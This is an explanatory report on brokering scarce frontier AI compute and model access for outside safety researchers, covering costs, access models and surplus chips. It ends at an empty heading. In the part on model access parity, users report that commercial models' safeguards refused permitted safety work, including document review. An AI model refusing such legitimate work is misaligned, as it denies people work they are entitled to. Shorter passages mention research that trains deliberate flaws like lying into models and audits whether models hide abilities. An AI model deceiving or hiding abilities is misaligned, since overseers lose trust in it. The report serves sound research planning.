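# Brokered access to scarce frontier AI computing for outside researchers

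## What is frontier compute, and what would a broker do?

Frontier compute means the newest AI chips in large, tightly connected clusters, or time on the most capable AI models that run on them. Much of it is held by AI companies and cloud firms. Outside researchers are people who study AI without working for one of the leading companies. They include university scientists, staff of small labs and nonprofits, and many of the people who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They usually work with far less compute. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four chips at a time.

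A broker is an organization that obtains computing from whoever holds it (the provider) and passes it on to outside researchers. It chooses among applicants, arranges the contracts and often helps when something breaks. How much a broker can do depends a good deal on what the computing is for, because different kinds of AI work need different machines.

### Chips, hours and weights

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many multiplications at once. People price and allocate computing in GPU-hours, and a GPU-hour is one chip used for one hour. In 2026, the company Reflection AI built a model called Beam. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the main stage of training ran on 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, or about 3.2 million GPU-hours. In a later stage, software scored the model's attempts at tasks and adjusted the model accordingly. This stage used about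 10,500 chips over four weeks, which would add seven million GPU-hours if all the chips ran throughout. Someone with four chips would need about 92 years to supply the GPU-hours for the main stage alone.

A model is a long list of numbers, called weights. Beam has about 501 billion of them. Training sets or changes the weights, and inference runs the finished model to get outputs. Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training that adapts a finished model to some purpose. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run or retrain the model without asking its maker. Companies that sell access to their models therefore tend to keep the weights to themselves and let customers send queries through an online interface (an API).

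### Why a large training run needs its chips wired together

During training, the chips process text in batches. Each chip takes a share of the batch and calculates how the weights should change to predict that text better. All the chips then exchange their results and apply the same combined correction before starting the next batch. *Agora* (2026), a paper about training over the internet, describes this as a sequence of barriers, since every copy of the model must hold identical weights at each step. A large model exceeds the memory of any single chip, so engineers split it across several chips, which must also pass intermediate results back and forth.

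One slow machine therefore holds up all the others. Engineers call this the straggler problem, and it appears in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account of training on a 504-chip cluster whose operators kept three of their 63 machines in reserve. Breakdowns are frequent at larger scale. *Agora* reports that Meta's training run for its Llama 3 405B model had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

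A short formula shows what communication costs. van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, takes it from the Belgian research institute IMEC:

T = 2L log(N) + 2K(N − 1)/(N × B) + γ/N

Here T is the total time, N the number of computing nodes, L the delay on the network, K the volume of data to exchange, B the bandwidth of the links and γ a factor for the calculation. Doubling N halves the last term, but the middle term rises slowly towards 2K/B as N grows. Past a certain point, then, adding chips hardly helps, and only faster links do. In IMEC's figures for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, communication took between 20 and 50 percent of the training time, depending on the generation of chip.

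Most inference depends less than training on fast links between chips. One copy of a large model still needs several chips with fast links between them, but separate copies can answer different questions without exchanging any data. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, considers slowing the links between chips as a policy tool, since this would hamper training and leave inference mostly unaffected. Van Berkel draws a similar contrast for data centres in orbit, where links between satellites are weak. Inference may be feasible there, but frontier training is unlikely to compete with training on the ground.

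A broker therefore cannot simply add up GPU-hours. Fifty spare chips at each of twenty sites total a thousand chips, which could answer queries or run a great many small experiments but could not do the work of a single thousand-chip cluster. Newer methods ease this limit somewhat by reducing traffic between chips, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains. But Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousand times less computing than frontier models of the time. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* argues that one company could spread a giant training run over data centres near 23 power plants. That plan assumes a purpose-built network between the sites, which a broker collecting spare chips from unrelated owners would not have.

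### What a researcher may receive

With raw chips, the researcher logs in to a machine, installs the software the work needs and loads a model whose weights are open to download. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trained reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on safety examples that the models themselves had generated. Because this training changed the models' weights, the researchers needed machines under their own control. All the experiments ran on only two NVIDIA H100 chips.

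Other projects need only a model's answers, and for those a provider can give credits, which are prepaid use of its service. Training GPT-3 had cost millions of dollars, but *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* (Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane, 2022) estimated that testing it for bias against Muslims had cost other researchers about $24, and at most $100. The $24 estimate assumed 10,000 prompts of about 20 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), answers of the same length, and a price of six cents per thousand tokens.

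The word "credits" can mislead, because a cloud firm's credits will also rent raw chips. It is more useful to distinguish types of access by how much of the machine the user controls. *NIST Cloud Computing Reference Architecture* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2011), a guide from the US standards agency, separates them by layer. A customer who rents bare infrastructure manages the operating system and everything above it, while a customer who rents finished software uses the application but cannot see the layers beneath it, and the provider manages nearly everything. A safety researcher using a hosted model is in the second position, and the company decides which version of the model answers and what it will refuse.

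Researchers need deeper access to a private model to answer some questions. In the discussion under *Model access for third parties*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one contributor distinguishes using a model to get work done from studying it. Studying a model may require fine-tuning it, reading its internal activity, or writing the start of its answer and seeing how it continues. Another contributor gives the example of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, which had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards when testing it before release. Evaluators have reason to want this because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

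More chips could not have replaced OpenAI's permission. A broker with money can queue to buy chips at a market price, but only the company that owns a private model can grant access to it. A broker for model access therefore has to persuade that company, and the broker's reputation may matter more than its budget. It also has to work out what access to request, since *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* found through interviews that researchers' access needs vary greatly by research area.

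### One request from application to publication

Suppose a university group wants to know how easily fine-tuning removes the safety training from an openly available model. It plans 30 runs, each on eight chips for 20 hours, which makes 4,800 GPU-hours. The department owns four chips, so the group goes to a broker. The broker works with one or more providers and a funder, who pays for the computing, the broker's staff, or both. The funder may be a government agency, a charity, or, if the computing is donated, the provider itself.

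A request like this could follow the procedure of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot, a US programme that draws on public computing centres and private companies. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The application is a request for resources of at most three pages, written differently from a grant proposal. The group explains its aim, method and experience, then shows how it calculated the 4,800 GPU-hours. For a hosted model, it would give its estimate in tokens, credits or dollars instead. The NAIRR Pilot also asks whether the work can run in pieces on separate machines. This work can, because the 30 runs do not depend on each other and each needs only eight linked chips. A group with no basis for its estimate can first request a start-up allocation of up to three months to measure how much computing it needs.

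Proposals are vetted next, in rounds held roughly once a month. Two or more reviewers read each one and judge whether the method is feasible and whether the team is ready to start and really needs the machines. Proposals that pass go to a matching committee with a representative from every provider. The committee may cut the amount of computing or offer a different machine from the one requested. Applicants hear the result within three months.

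Somebody then has to agree on who may use the account, for what purpose and until when, and who is responsible for misuse. Public rules often leave out some of these terms. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to AI models or computing. Six did not state how long access lasts, and between five and seven, depending on how one reads the wording, did not say who is liable. The researcher's employer may also have its own conditions. At one US university, where Lavinda led the project, policy required a review even of free AI tools. Eighteen days after a request to use a 25-seat workspace that a provider had already awarded, the only response was an automated ticket. This is a single case, but it shows that researchers may not be able to start work as soon as they are awarded access.

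Once the group has its terms, setting up accounts with the provider takes one to three weeks under the NAIRR Pilot. On a shared cluster, the group submits its runs to a scheduler, a program that holds jobs in a queue until enough chips are free. On a commercial cloud, it starts and stops the machines itself and pays, or draws on its award, for as long as they are on. At this stage, software can fail to install or a run can crash overnight, and who helps the group fix such problems depends on the form of the broker.

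The group has 12 months to use its allocation, must report on progress, and publishes afterwards. The NAIRR Pilot requires open release of the results and lists each lead researcher and allocation on its website. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language model projects, found that cloud firms often make a similar deal, giving research credits in exchange for open publication.

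### Agent, buyer or operator

A broker does not need to hold any computing itself. It can take applications, arrange the review and introduce successful researchers to a provider, which then opens their accounts and runs the machines. The NAIRR Pilot largely works this way. Its *Management and Governance* page describes an allocations group that manages requests and awards, and another group that guides new users. Under the policies of ACCESS, the US programme that allocates time on many of the same machines, public centres operate and maintain their own resources and approve requests to use them.

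A buyer pays providers and then resells the computing or gives it away. CloudBank, through which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) offers researchers commercial cloud services, gives it away. Awards are in dollars. According to ACCESS's *CloudBank Research* page, CloudBank opens accounts in the researcher's name at firms such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, charges usage against the award and sends alerts about spending. It has no machines, queue or storage of its own. The University of Central Florida's *NSF CloudBank* page tells staff that researchers never see an invoice but have to run everything themselves.

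An operator runs the machines itself but doesn't have to own them. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, rents ten servers from Oracle, each with eight NVIDIA A100 chips. CAIS manages the scheduler and the shared storage, and users with a problem write to its staff on Slack or by email.

Buying chips, running them and vetting applicants are separate jobs, and one body need not do all of them. A forum post, *Just Compute*, proposed a charity that would buy advanced chips and share them among academics and nonprofits. A reader asked why the people who judge applications should also run a data centre, and why researchers should prefer computing to money. The proposer agreed that running a data centre was probably too much overhead, but still wanted to give out computing, arguing that a charity that specialised in it would be efficient to administer and easy to explain to donors.

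### What the provider wants promised

A provider that admits outside researchers through a broker takes on some risk and will want control over what they do. When the researchers use models, the worry is misuse. Anderljung and colleagues expected companies to prefer APIs partly because an API lets them monitor queries and cut off a user. A provider of raw chips sees less of what users do. Cloud firms can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that safety research is harder to distinguish from research that makes models more capable. An operator can check people and projects before granting access. CAIS, for example, admits only work that it has approved in advance, and a lead researcher may at first add no more than four collaborators. An agent that only matches researchers with providers has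 to leave such checks to the provider.

Providers also want to limit how much help they must give. Supporting a donated cluster can take more of the donor's engineers' time than expected, particularly if the users have never run a job on that scale. The NAIRR Pilot asks applicants whether support from the provider's staff will be essential, helpful or unnecessary, so a provider can judge the burden before it accepts. A broker with its own support staff can take on most of that work, and CAIS's *Compute Cluster* page advertises a dedicated support team.

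The last promise is confidentiality. A company that opens an unreleased model to outsiders exposes its weights to theft and its methods to competitors. One contributor to the discussion under *Model access for third parties* warns that even a fine-tuning interface might leak sensitive intellectual property. RUSI, a British defence think tank, has published a framework for handling these risks, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Researchers also have unpublished ideas or patients' data to protect, and may not want a company to read their plans. Dahan and colleagues note that NAIRR Pilot applicants who ask only for government-funded machines can have their proposals hidden from the private partners. Applicants who want a company's chips or models have to let its representative see the request.

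## How much computing do outside safety researchers need, and how much do they have?

Few figures exist on how much computing outside researchers have. The four-chip figure for the typical academic comes from a 2024 survey, and Allen and Taufer add that 85 percent of its respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Most therefore could not rent more when a project outgrew their department's machines. The survey covered only academics. A safety nonprofit with large donors may have far more computing, and a researcher working alone may have less.

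Academics' access also varies a lot. US researchers can apply for time on national machines, but from 2014 to 2023 the country's most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71 percent of the users and roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Research spending is also uneven. In the latest year of a survey of US computing departments, it rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million at the 90th percentile but hardly changed at the 25th.

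### The gap between companies and universities

Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Universities produced one on their own and another five jointly with companies. The research institute Epoch AI picks the models by hand, for reasons such as record results, historical importance or many citations, so the list is not a full count. It shows who builds the models that attract attention, but it is weak evidence of how much computing universities have. It would also leave out a university group that tests or fine-tunes somebody else's model, as many safety researchers do.

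Growth rates are more informative about computing, though the published ones measure different things. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six, which means it doubles roughly every five months. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a database of more than 3,000 models, shows growth of 4.4-fold a year since 2010 for notable models of all kinds. Stanford HAI's figure of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 is for the combined capacity of all the world's AI chips, which has reached the equivalent of 17.1 million NVIDIA H100s.

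If computing at the frontier grows fivefold a year, a group whose computing stays fixed will fall behind by another factor of 25 in two years. Epoch AI found that most of the growth in training computing has come from higher spending, so better chips alone will not close that gap.

Epoch AI also argues that most of the world's AI computing probably goes to users other than the top frontier companies, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing has been growing faster than the total and may become a much larger share within a few years. A broker therefore has other providers to approach, but outside researchers must compete for those chips with customers who can pay more.

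Universities also lack information about models that more computing would not give them, such as training code. Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that as models become less open, universities find it harder to examine them, reproduce results or dispute what companies say about them. Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it open source for only four.

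### What different kinds of safety work need

A common rule of thumb gives a rough budget for work on raw chips. Training a model takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training text. Running the model over existing text takes about 2 × N × D, because the chips do not have to calculate any corrections to the weights. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at best and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice, which comes to 1.44 × 10^18 per GPU-hour. On those assumptions, some typical jobs would cost:

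| Work | Example | GPU-hours | Time on four H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Run a model of 8 billion weights over a billion tokens | 11 | 3 hours |
| Fine-tuning | Train the same model on 100 million tokens | 3.3 | 50 minutes |
| Models with known flaws | Repeat that fine-tuning for 30 versions | 100 | 1 day |
| Pretraining, small | 1 billion weights, 20 billion tokens | 83 | 21 hours |
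| Pretraining, medium | 10 billion weights, 200 billion tokens | 8,300 | 87 days |
| Pretraining, large | 100 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens | 830,000 | 24 years |

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity to work out how it reaches its answers. They need the model's weights, or an interface that exposes this activity. Running the model is the least demanding part of the work. A recording of one layer's activity over a billion tokens would take up about eight terabytes, if the layer produces 4,096 numbers per token at two bytes each, and researchers often then train further tools on these recordings.

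Memory often limits fine-tuning before time does. Standard methods keep about 16 bytes in memory for every weight they adjust, so fully fine-tuning a model with eight billion weights takes about 128 gigabytes, which requires two H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Some methods use less memory by adjusting only a small set of added weights. A researcher can also pay a company to fine-tune a model it hosts. In 2022, OpenAI charged $120 to fine-tune GPT-3 on a million tokens, according to Anderljung and colleagues.

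Some researchers deliberately train a flaw into a small model, such as a habit of lying in certain situations, and then test whether a detection method finds it. Training one model costs little, but a convincing test needs many models with different flaws, plus clean versions for comparison, and each failed training run adds to the cost. Training also costs more if the model has to learn by trial and error, because it must generate each answer before the answer can be scored.

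Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. To test, for example, whether leaving dangerous material out of that text keeps a model from learning it, safety researchers would have to train at least two models, one with the material and one without. The examples in the table use 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio for getting the most from a fixed amount of computing. The formula then becomes 120 × N², so a model with ten times as many weights needs a hundred times the computing. The 80 older A100 chips in the CAIS cluster would need almost four years for the largest run in the table, even if nobody else used them.

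The cost of running an evaluation depends mostly on how many tokens the model uses. The bias test of GPT-3 that Anderljung and colleagues priced at $24 used about 400,000. If an evaluator instead gave a model 100 long programming tasks, with ten attempts at each and a million tokens per attempt, the test would use a billion tokens and cost $10,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million. Evaluators pay again for each additional model they test and each time they repeat the test after a company updates a model.

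### What AI agents cost

A newer need is for AI agents that do part of the research, since they can now write code, run experiments and monitor them for hours at a time. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, an outside researcher would use up a $50,000 grant in about 21 days, and a fellow with $15,000 a month for computing would use up each month's money in about six days. Over 250 working days, AI use alone would cost $600,000 per researcher, or $6 million a year for a nonprofit with ten researchers.

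The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI does not pay its own list prices, and people use more when they don't see a bill. Its researchers also mostly work on improving models, which may suit agents better than some safety work does. The $2,400 measures use, not benefit. OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code that serves models. An outsider could probably get a good part of the value for much less money by giving agents only the tasks they do well.

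The figure may soon be out of date, though. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, estimated this growth rate by valuing researchers' use at list prices and looking for points where growth sped up or slowed down. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's data, *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, equivalent to doubling every five or six weeks. Adoption outside the company was lower and more uneven. Growth at OpenAI's pace cannot last long, but after even two more doublings the $50,000 grant would last only about five days.

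It is harder to say whether agents are worth their cost. METR (2026) compares the costs of human and AI research, counting tokens, computing for experiments and labour. It estimates that each 1 percent gain on NanoGPT, a small language model often used to test training methods, takes about $2,500 of human labour. METR also warns that agents may do well on textbook problems of this kind without being able to improve the highly tuned methods that frontier companies use. A broker that gives researchers better access to models could also increase their demand for raw chips, because a researcher whose agent proposes ten promising experiments in a day needs chips to run them.

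### The argument for model access parity

More money would not get outside safety researchers the best models if companies did not sell them. *Model access for third parties*, written in late June 2026, argues that these researchers should have models about as good as those that AI company staff use, which it calls model access parity. The author expects outsiders to be able to spend billions of dollars, largely from philanthropy, on AI labour during the most important years of AI development, but also expects companies to keep their best models to themselves for some months or never release them. The paper suggests that closing this gap in access might do more good than making outside organisations ten times larger.

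The author wrote that in late June the public could not buy the most powerful internal models at any price. Anthropic had said it would first deploy its Mythos 5 model through Project Glasswing, a scheme for organisations with critical software to defend. Few if any safety groups were among them. Glasswing chose members for the importance of their systems, so a safety group with excellent security would not have qualified. This is a problem for a broker, which can help its researchers meet a security standard but has much less influence over whom a company wants to help.

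The best-known number in the post is that insiders' advantage could grow from 2 to 60 times. It rests on uplift, meaning how many times faster research goes with AI than without it. Let U(T) be the uplift from the best internal model at time T, and δ the delay before outsiders get that model. The insiders' advantage is then:

U(T) / U(T − δ)

If uplift doubles every year, a six-month delay always costs outsiders a factor of about 1.4. The author assumes faster growth than this, with each doubling taking less time than the last, so that the same six months costs more and more. The figures come from the AI Futures model, a forecast of how AI might speed up its own development:

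| Date | Uplift for insiders | Outsiders three months behind | Outsiders six months behind | Insiders' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | about 2 | about 1.5 | 1.4 to 1.9 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 | 9 to 25 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 | 20 to 190 |

The last column, calculated by dividing the others, runs from 1.4 to 190. The author does not show how the range of 2 to 60 was derived from it. More importantly, nearly all of the advantage appears within one year, and only if AI research takes off as the model predicts. In June 2028 the gap is below 2 even with a six-month delay. If progress is steadier, the gap should stay around that size, which would inconvenience outsiders but hardly make their work pointless.

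The author also warns that the table probably overstates the gap, because it measures uplift in software research, where AI helps a lot, and outsiders will often do work where AI helps less. A team persuading legislators would lose less by using an older model than a team auditing code. The estimate also depends on outsiders being able to pay for as much AI as they can use. The author is optimistic that they can, provided that companies charge no markup, and suggests that funders invest in computing now as a hedge against rising prices. At $2,400 a day, a thousand outside researchers would cost $600 million a year, which fits within the billions the author expects. Three more doublings in use would raise the cost to $4.8 billion.

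Some replies to *Model access for third parties* strengthen its case. One contributor expects most good safety work to happen outside the leading company when it matters most, at least because nobody knows which company will lead. Even safety staff at that company might lose access if it restricts its best model to a small group. Another contributor questions how companies could keep their revenue growing if they stopped releasing better models. The author, who had called it plausible that the current generation would be the last that almost anyone could buy, replied that the chance was perhaps 10 percent.

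The sharpest disagreement was over safeguards, the filters and refusals that a company adds to the models it sells. The author had not seen safety researchers complain that refusals blocked their work, and did not expect safeguards to matter much. Several contributors then raised complaints. One said that safeguards against hacking had been a huge problem for research on controlling untrustworthy AI. A METR employee said that always having to work under the safeguards on Fable, the public counterpart of Mythos, would badly hurt the group's ability to measure how well AI does AI research. A strategy researcher reported fairly frequent refusals over about five days, though the work was only reviewing documents and thinking through arguments.

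Others had no trouble. One contributor had used Fable for about two million tokens of interpretability work on small models without triggering the filter, and suggested that something earlier in another user's conversation had caused that user's refusals. These are a handful of anecdotes from the model's first weeks, and companies can change their filters at any time, but they show that researchers who pay for a model may still be unable to use it for safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic had programmes through which security researchers could apply for looser safeguards on hacking, but one contributor knew of no equivalent for AI research. A broker could usefully negotiate one.

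### Cheap research and open models

Much safety research, however, needs very little computing. *ThinkSafe* needed two chips, and most entries in the table of GPU-hours amount to about a day or less on four chips. Allen and Taufer point out that academics have long responded to scarce computing by developing ideas that others later used at scale. Chesterman and Loy think universities should not try to compete at the technological frontier, and would do better as independent judges of research quality.

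Published papers are a biased guide to what researchers need, however, because people with four chips choose questions they can study with four chips, and the experiments they couldn't run don't appear in papers. Existing safety research shows that useful work is possible with little computing, but more computing could still add a lot. The pretraining figures suggest that the missing work would involve larger models, since a controlled comparison that takes a couple of days on four chips with models of one billion weights would take about six months with models of ten billion.

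In a 2022 article for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, Anderljung and colleagues made a different case for modest budgets. They argued that academics would increasingly need access to large pretrained models, and that a public programme offering only chips and data would not meet that need. They estimated that training one model the size of DeepMind's Gopher would cost about $9.5 million. The same money would give each of the 19,000 AI PhD students in the United States $500, which is five times the cost of a paper on bias in language models. Access through an API would also spare researchers the engineering work of running a large model. Anderljung and colleagues wanted the planned national AI resource to host models itself and to let researchers spend their computing budgets on models that companies host.

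Much of this has held up. Stanford HAI reports that API access was the most common form of release in 2025, covering 45 of the 95 notable models. But the $500 figure dates from when researchers mainly studied models and did not also use them to do research. At OpenAI's median rate, it would pay for about a fifth of a day. The GovAI argument is still right for projects in which researchers ask a model questions and analyse the answers. Researchers who want agents to do a share of the work need both model access and a large budget.

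Anderljung and colleagues also expected companies to become more reluctant to let others download their models, but the evidence for this is more mixed. Open weights with no restrictions on use were the second most common form of release in 2025, and by late 2026 the best open-weight models were only some months behind the leading closed ones. An open model is usually better than an API for developing a new interpretability method or testing how easily fine-tuning removes safeguards. A researcher who has the weights can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model.

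Researchers run short of chips again when they study the largest open models. A model of 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so holding it takes 13 H100s. Four H100s have 320 gigabytes. Researchers can compress the weights to one byte each and fit the model on seven chips, but compression may alter the behaviour they want to study. Smaller models are often good enough. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer weights, according to Stanford HAI. It fits on one 80-gigabyte chip when it is only answering questions, but fully fine-tuning it would take at least seven.

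Open models are a weaker answer to the parity argument. If they are some months behind the models that companies sell, they are even further behind the ones that companies keep private, and on the AI Futures figures a few extra months could be a serious disadvantage by 2029. Research on an open model also cannot establish how a particular private model behaves, so an auditor who wants to know whether a new OpenAI model hides its abilities has to test that model.

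Many groups that work on methods could do most of their research on small open models with the chips they already have. They would then need a much larger machine for a few days to test whether the result holds in a model with 500 billion weights. A single group would have little reason to buy 13 chips for that test, but a broker could lend the same machine to dozens of groups in turn.

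## Where does surplus capacity come from, and can research run on it?

A broker that wants to lend researchers a large machine for a few days at a time may not have to buy one. Companies have chips that sit idle for hours, weeks or months, even while other customers cannot find any to rent. A company loses little by sharing these chips while it has no other use for them, but it may want them back at short notice.

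### Why chips stand idle during a shortage

The shortage itself is part of the cause. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that in early 2026 on-demand chips, which customers rent by the hour with no commitment, were sold out. Customers who already had some kept them despite price rises, presumably because they doubted they could get them back. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm that also helps AI companies find chips to rent, adds that most rentals run for at least six months. Neoclouds, the firms that specialise in renting out GPUs, prefer contracts of two or three years, or five for very large clusters. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, wrote that CoreWeave, one of the biggest neoclouds, had lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three.

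A developer's need for chips changes much faster than that. It may train a model for two months, then stop to study the results and prepare the next run, but it pays rent throughout. Suppose a startup rents 1,000 H100s at $2.35 an hour, SemiAnalysis's figure for a one-year contract in March 2026. Three idle weeks would cost it about $1.2 million and waste 504,000 GPU-hours, enough for about a hundred fine-tuning studies of 4,800 GPU-hours each.

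Other capacity becomes spare when a plan fails. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also develops the Grok models and owns large AI data centres. It rented one of these, Colossus 1 in Memphis, to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX could not make the site work for Grok. Its engineers tried to connect the site to two other campuses more than ten miles away, but ran into delays on the links, an ageing network and a mix of chip generations. Musk has since put aside some of the company's own AI projects. SpaceX now earns more than half its money by renting computing to Anthropic and Google, according to *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026).

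A failed plan creates surplus capacity only if someone has already bought the chips. In early 2026, rising memory prices made servers so expensive that some operators delayed or cancelled new clusters, and SemiAnalysis counts these delays and cancellations among the causes of the shortage.

New chips can also displace old ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a JPMorgan estimate from June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. But older chips do not become idle on a fixed schedule. In the spring, SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts, some until 2028, at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. They did so partly because H100s could still be the best value for training, even though the newest systems were better at running very large models.

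Finally, operators keep some machines in reserve to replace ones that fail. The 504-chip cluster kept three of its 63 machines, or 24 chips, as spares. A job that could stop immediately might run on them until they are needed.

### Rents rose for months, then slipped in November

Chip rents have fallen sharply before. Cheah's *$2 H100s* described a slump to about $2 an hour in late 2024, when Nvidia's Blackwell chips were first reaching OpenAI. Blackwell succeeded Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. SemiAnalysis's one-year price for an H100 then rose from a low of $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although many observers had expected Hopper rents to keep falling as Blackwell spread. Tunguz reported in the spring that Blackwell chips had reached $4.08 an hour, up from $2.75 two months earlier.

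Rents turned in the autumn. Ornn, a company that compiles price indices from completed rentals, recorded falls for three types of chip by 24 November. SpaceX资讯 (2026), in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, a report from the Chinese news service Cailianshe, gives the prices and the size of each fall, from which one can work out the approximate peaks:

| Chip | Peak | Price on 24 November 2026 | Fall |
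|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | $7.80 on 11 November | $6.53 | 16% |
| B200 (Blackwell) | $9.95 on 8 November | $9.07 | 8.8% |
| B300 (Blackwell) | $14.30 in mid-October | $10.87 | 24% |

Even after its price fell, the B200 cost 48 percent more in late November than in late August, so the drop did not make it affordable for researchers who had been priced out in the summer.

These prices depend on what each index measures. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that in mid-October an index of neocloud transactions for the H100 stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised prices was $3.53, or 29 percent more. A provider that valued a donation at its advertised price would therefore overstate the gift. The $2.74 is also far below Ornn's $6.53 for an H200 five weeks later, although the two chips calculate at the same speed and differ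 mainly in memory. The indices probably cover different kinds of contract. SemiAnalysis argues that most rentals are made under privately negotiated contracts, which indices built on posted or hourly prices miss.

Better price figures may be coming. On 1 December, the financial data company S&P Global began publishing 16 daily prices for four Nvidia chips (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). Each chip has separate prices for on-demand and interruptible use, in dollars per GPU-hour and per million output tokens. If buyers and sellers adopt these prices, a broker could use them to judge how large a discount it should get for accepting interruptions.

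Companies with too many chips have been reselling them. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, from 3 December, drew on conversations with commercial brokers, who match buyers and sellers of computing for a fee. Citing that article, *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one well-known startup was reselling computing even though its main business brought in tens of millions of dollars a month. It adds that a server broker expected more AI firms to rent out their clusters between training runs, and that prices on some long leases had dropped 30 to 40 percent within a few weeks. Such resale began before the November slide. SemiAnalysis had heard of renters dividing up their clusters and subletting them at the height of the shortage.

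The evidence for a general glut is weaker. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply", but The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* found that firms that lease and resell computing were having more trouble getting enough. Both can be true, because a spare cluster may have the wrong chips for a particular customer or become available in the wrong month. Anthropic, which had more money and more uses for chips than any startup, recently took over excess capacity that SpaceX's AI unit had bought, according to Faisal. A broker looking for surplus will often bid against such buyers.

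### The 50,000 returned H200s

The largest reported batch of surplus chips also came from SpaceX. In the last week of November, SemiAnalysis told clients that Anthropic would not renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was already offering the chips to new tenants for use from early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour, 23 percent below Ornn's price for 24 November.

Neither company had confirmed this when Taiwan's *Liberty Times* (自由時報) published *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) on 27 November, and the original note is not public. The note also conflicted with Musk's earlier statements. According to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, Anthropic executives told analysts earlier in November that the agreement would not continue past the middle of 2027. Some days later, Musk said Anthropic had told him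 it would very probably keep renting and wanted much more. He did not withdraw this after the note came out, and added that Google wanted to rent more too. Anthropic may simply want newer chips rather than these. Musk also has an obvious interest in making demand look strong.

Even a small part of the batch would be a lot for outside researchers. One percent is 500 chips, which would cost $21.9 million a year at $5 an hour:

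500 × 8,760 hours × $5 = $21.9 million

That is over six times as many chips as CAIS has in its cluster, and the chips are newer. They would supply 4.38 million GPU-hours a year, more than the main training stage of Reflection AI's Beam used. They are also well suited to the largest open models. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so an eight-chip server has 1,128 gigabytes, enough to hold the 500-billion-weight model that would fill 13 H100s. Five hundred chips would make 62 such servers.

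A donation of this size would cost SpaceX the full $22 million in rent if it had a paying tenant for the chips. If the chips would otherwise stand idle, the main extra cost would be electricity. Assuming 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, and ten cents per kilowatt-hour, 500 chips would use about $660,000 of electricity a year, or 3 percent of the rent. This difference is the economic case for donating surplus capacity, but it also makes donations unreliable, because finding a tenant would raise the donor's cost more than thirtyfold.

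### How a job survives an interruption

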